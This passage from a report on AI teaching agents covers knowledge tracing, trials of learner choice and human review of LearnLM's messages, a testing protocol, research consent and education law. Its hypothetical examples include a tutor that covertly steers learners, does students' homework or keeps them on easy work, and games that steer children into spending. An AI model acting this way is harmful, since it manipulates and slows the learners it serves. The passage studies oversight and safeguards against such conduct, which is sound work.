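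The way knowledge tracing updates its estimates helps explain how fear of a loss can distort a student's choices. With the default settings in Noh and colleagues' study, one wrong answer lowers an estimate of 0.60 to 0.34 but barely changes an estimate of 0.25. A student who wants to avoid losses will therefore put off the half-learned skill. Restricting the skills or problems available to simulated learners reduced the waste for those who chose badly and had little effect on the others. Nobody has tested these limits on students, who might resent them or find ways around them.

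The best classroom evidence concerns a much smaller kind of choice. In *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) gave the 265 pupils in the bandit trial described earlier one of four versions of a program about money. Two versions used the bandit method to select exercises, and two followed the expert's fixed sequence. In one version of each pair, children could choose the objects that appeared in an exercise, such as what they were pretending to buy, but this did not affect its difficulty.

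Over four sessions, children with the adaptive sequence improved from 6.74 to 9.38 on a 20-point test, and those with the fixed sequence from 6.83 to 8.36. Letting children choose objects seemed to help learning in the adaptive version and harm it in the fixed one. This interaction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the reported F statistic doesn't match that p-value, although the reported effect size does. Clément and colleagues suggest that the choice became a distraction when the exercises did not suit the child.

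Children who could choose felt significantly better during the sessions. Their motivation scores were also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.064), so the abstract's claim that choice enhances motivation is too strong. Similarly, in a learning environment for Python programming, students with more control and more information were more engaged and motivated but did not learn more. The researchers attributed the lack of extra learning to the burden of making decisions.

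*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026), which describes the Python study, proposes that designers specify who can start, veto or override each decision. It distinguishes this authority from engagement, because a student can click constantly while the system makes every important decision. By this standard, the children in Clément and colleagues' trial had no authority over what they learned. The trial gives some evidence that harmless choices can make practice pleasant, but it did not test learner control as a check on the agent.

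### Teachers who review the agent's messages

Young learners often can't judge whether a tutor is teaching them well, so a teacher may have to do it for them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested one form of review with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools in the United Kingdom. LearnLM is a language model that Google trained for teaching, and Eedi runs a mathematics platform. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 students a prewritten hint. For the other 74, it randomly assigned each session to a human tutor or to LearnLM. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor checked every message before the student saw it.

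The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and 76.4% with at most two characters changed. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a student had lost patience. Another 19.5% changed the tone.

A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors. But it covered only the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so it could have missed errors in the drafts they had approved. A high approval rate can mean that the drafts were good or that busy tutors stopped reading closely. Researchers could test which by planting a few known errors in a simulation without students and counting how many the tutors caught.

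| Help after a mistake | Correct on second attempt | Correct on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human reviewer | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The next unit covered a new topic, so the last column is the better measure of learning. On that measure, LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than the human tutors (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4), with an estimated 93.6% probability that it was better. This is encouraging, but a small disadvantage is still possible. Students also had longer conversations on average in the LearnLM sessions, according to an Eedi executive quoted in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). The extra time could explain part of any benefit, as it could in the Taiwan trial.

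The trial had no group that used LearnLM without a reviewer, so it can't show how much the review contributed. It also tested the review of single messages rather than a teaching policy that runs for months. The researchers say they could not isolate cumulative effects because each student could switch between LearnLM and a human tutor from one session to the next.

A policy can be harmful even if each message is acceptable on its own. Each lesson in the slow language course might look fine to a teacher, who would see the problem only by comparing the whole course with a faster one. Sampling can also miss harm to a few students. Suppose a tutor does the homework for 2% of its students, and a teacher reads one conversation from each of 100 students chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the affected students is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. More often the teacher would see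 one or two cases and might take them for isolated mistakes.

To review the policy, a teacher would need to see the agent's objective, the exercises it plans for the coming weeks, and a summary of how its choices differ between groups of students. The teacher would also need the power to pause the agent. The trial by Google and Eedi provides no evidence on whether teachers would have the time or training to use this information and power.

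### A protocol for testing a teaching agent

Trials can reveal patterns that neither a student nor a teacher would notice. The protocol below combines fixes for the weaknesses in the experiments on tutors, games and steering. Researchers would register it publicly before they begin, so that nobody could pick the most flattering result afterwards.

| Part of the protocol | What researchers do | Problem it can detect |
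|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Assign some learners at random to a fixed sequence, and record everyone's practice time | Complicated planning that adds nothing |
| Unaided test | Test learners without the agent, its hints or other AI | High practice scores that depend on help |
| Delayed test | Test again with new questions two or three months later | Gains that fade |
| Transfer test | Set a different task that needs the same skill | Learning that works only in the agent's own exercises |
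| Subgroup results | Report results for groups named in advance | Harm to people whom the learner model fits badly |
| Measure of wants | Offer the same free choices before and after | Changes in tastes or goals |
| Stopping rule | Decide in advance how much harm ends the trial | Serious harm while the trial is still running |

Such a trial would need about 700 learners in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a harm of half a standard deviation in a subgroup, it would need about 63 members of that subgroup in each group, or about 2,500 students in total if the subgroup makes up 5% of students. A small developer could start with the unaided test and the simple comparison, which would reveal the kind of harm that Bastani and colleagues found.

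What learners want is the hardest item to measure, because people's tastes change even without an agent. Suppose 60% of students in both groups choose a hard problem over an easy one before the course. Afterwards, 40% of the agent's students do so, compared with 55% of those in the fixed sequence. The share fell by 20 points with the agent and 5 points without it, so the agent's estimated effect is a 15-point drop. Researchers should offer these choices outside the agent's control, without rewarding either option. They should also ask learners at the start which changes they would welcome.

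A stopping rule requires repeated checks, which make false alarms more likely. If researchers compare the groups five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference by luck is about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%. A looser threshold may be wise for detecting harm, because ending the trial of a harmless tutor does much less harm than continuing with a damaging one. Someone other than the developer should see the interim results and have the authority to stop the trial.

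A pass applies only to the version researchers tested. If the developer changes the reward, retrains the policy or uses the tutor with younger students, at least the unaided and subgroup tests need repeating.

### Consent and debriefing

Consent is difficult in experiments on covert steering because telling people exactly how an agent will influence them may change the result. One compromise is to tell them that they may be influenced, but not when. In the trial by Google and Eedi, students consented after learning that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in every session. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, part of the company that supplied the model, gave the protocol a favourable opinion. A committee with no connection to the developer would be a stronger safeguard.

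Researchers could explain in the consent form for a steering game that a program may arrange the rewards to influence the player's choices, and that they will reveal the target afterwards. They could also give half the players a more specific warning and compare the two groups to see whether a warning protects people. The experiments with the two squares left that question open.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Psychologists must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. The Common Rule, the US federal rules for research on people, exempts certain low-risk behavioural experiments on adults from some requirements, but an experiment involving deception qualifies only if participants agree in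 advance to being unaware of or misled about the experiment's purpose.

An explanation may not undo what someone has learned from experience. After an experiment with hidden rewards, researchers could show players the rewards from both squares, then let them play again with every reward visible. If players still favoured the target, they would need further practice without steering. Correction matters more when people could carry a belief into ordinary life, such as one about which food causes an illness. Researchers should not teach such a belief without good evidence that the correction works.

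The Common Rule mainly covers research that US federal agencies conduct or support. A company that pays for its own tests of difficulty or matchmaking can therefore fall outside it, even if the tests involve far more people than a university experiment.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of harmful influence since 2 February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company therefore can't avoid a ban merely by showing that it didn't intend the distortion.

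A game that targeted children and steered them into ruinous spending could meet this standard. The tutor that accustoms students to easy work probably would not, even though it meets the four criteria for manipulation discussed earlier. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, which a teaching agent could cause, but its main examples are harm to health and finances. A year of slower learning is unlikely to count as significant harm.

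The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. A school tutor therefore can't use a webcam to detect boredom, but it can generally estimate boredom from wrong answers and skipped exercises. Typing rhythm is a harder case, because biometric data can include behavioural characteristics. The ban doesn't cover a game played at home, though emotion recognition there would count as high-risk.

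Schools' adaptive tutors come under a different part of the Act. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, including when the purpose is to steer the learning process. This covers a tutor that uses students' answers to choose their next exercise. The provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

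Some systems on the list can avoid these duties if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception. A learner model that predicts an individual student's performance looks like profiling, so most teaching agents in schools should remain covered. A general chatbot that a student uses for homework may not be covered, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose.

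England relies on guidance for AI products used in schools and colleges. The Department for Education last updated its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), on 19 January 2026, adding sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Lydia Chantler-Hicks reports in Schools Week that AI tools should look for signs of distress and alert safeguarding staff. In a speech on the update, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, said the standards also prevent AI from "acting as a substitute for cognitive development".

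The standards address chatbots that do students' thinking for them, and they make suppliers responsible for ensuring that companies further up the supply chain meet the standards. But they concern generative AI, so in a system like the one in Taipei they would apply to the chatbot, and it is less clear whether they would cover a separate program that picks problems from a fixed collection. What the standards require in practice is also still being worked out, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites examples to illustrate it.

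The main US federal rule on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, covers how data is collected and used rather than how children are taught. Services that are directed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the child's personal information. Amendments with a compliance date of 22 April 2026 require separate consent for many disclosures to third parties and forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

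A service that recognises a child only by a device identifier may personalise its content without consent, but it may not use the identifier to build a profile of that child. Making a game's next board easier after three losses seems to be permitted, while storing a detailed model of the child's skill and patience seems closer to building a profile. The Federal Trade Commission also proposed restricting notifications that encourage children to use a service more, but left this out of the final amendments.

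The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect their children's education records and ask for corrections at schools that receive federal education funding. If a tutor's stored estimate of mastery counts as such a record, parents have a legal right to see some of what an open learner model would show.

| System | EU AI Act | England's standards | US children's data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
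| School tutor that selects exercises | High-risk duties from December 2027, and the bans now | Clearly relevant only if it uses generative AI | Applies to data from children under 13 |
| Chatbot for use in lessons | High-risk if intended to evaluate learning, and the bans now | Yes | Applies to data from children under 13 |
| Language app for adults at home | Mainly the bans | No | No |
| Free puzzle game | Mainly the bans | No | Only if directed at children under 13 or aware of their age |

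All three sets of rules would allow the slow language course if its customers were adults. Consumer law might apply if the company lied about how quickly people learn, but the company could avoid this by making no promise about speed. A 14-year-old who plays a game designed to hold players back is too old for the US rule and may not suffer enough harm for the EU bans to apply. An independent trial against a simpler course or game would protect these learners better than the present rules do, but none of those rules requires the company to run one.
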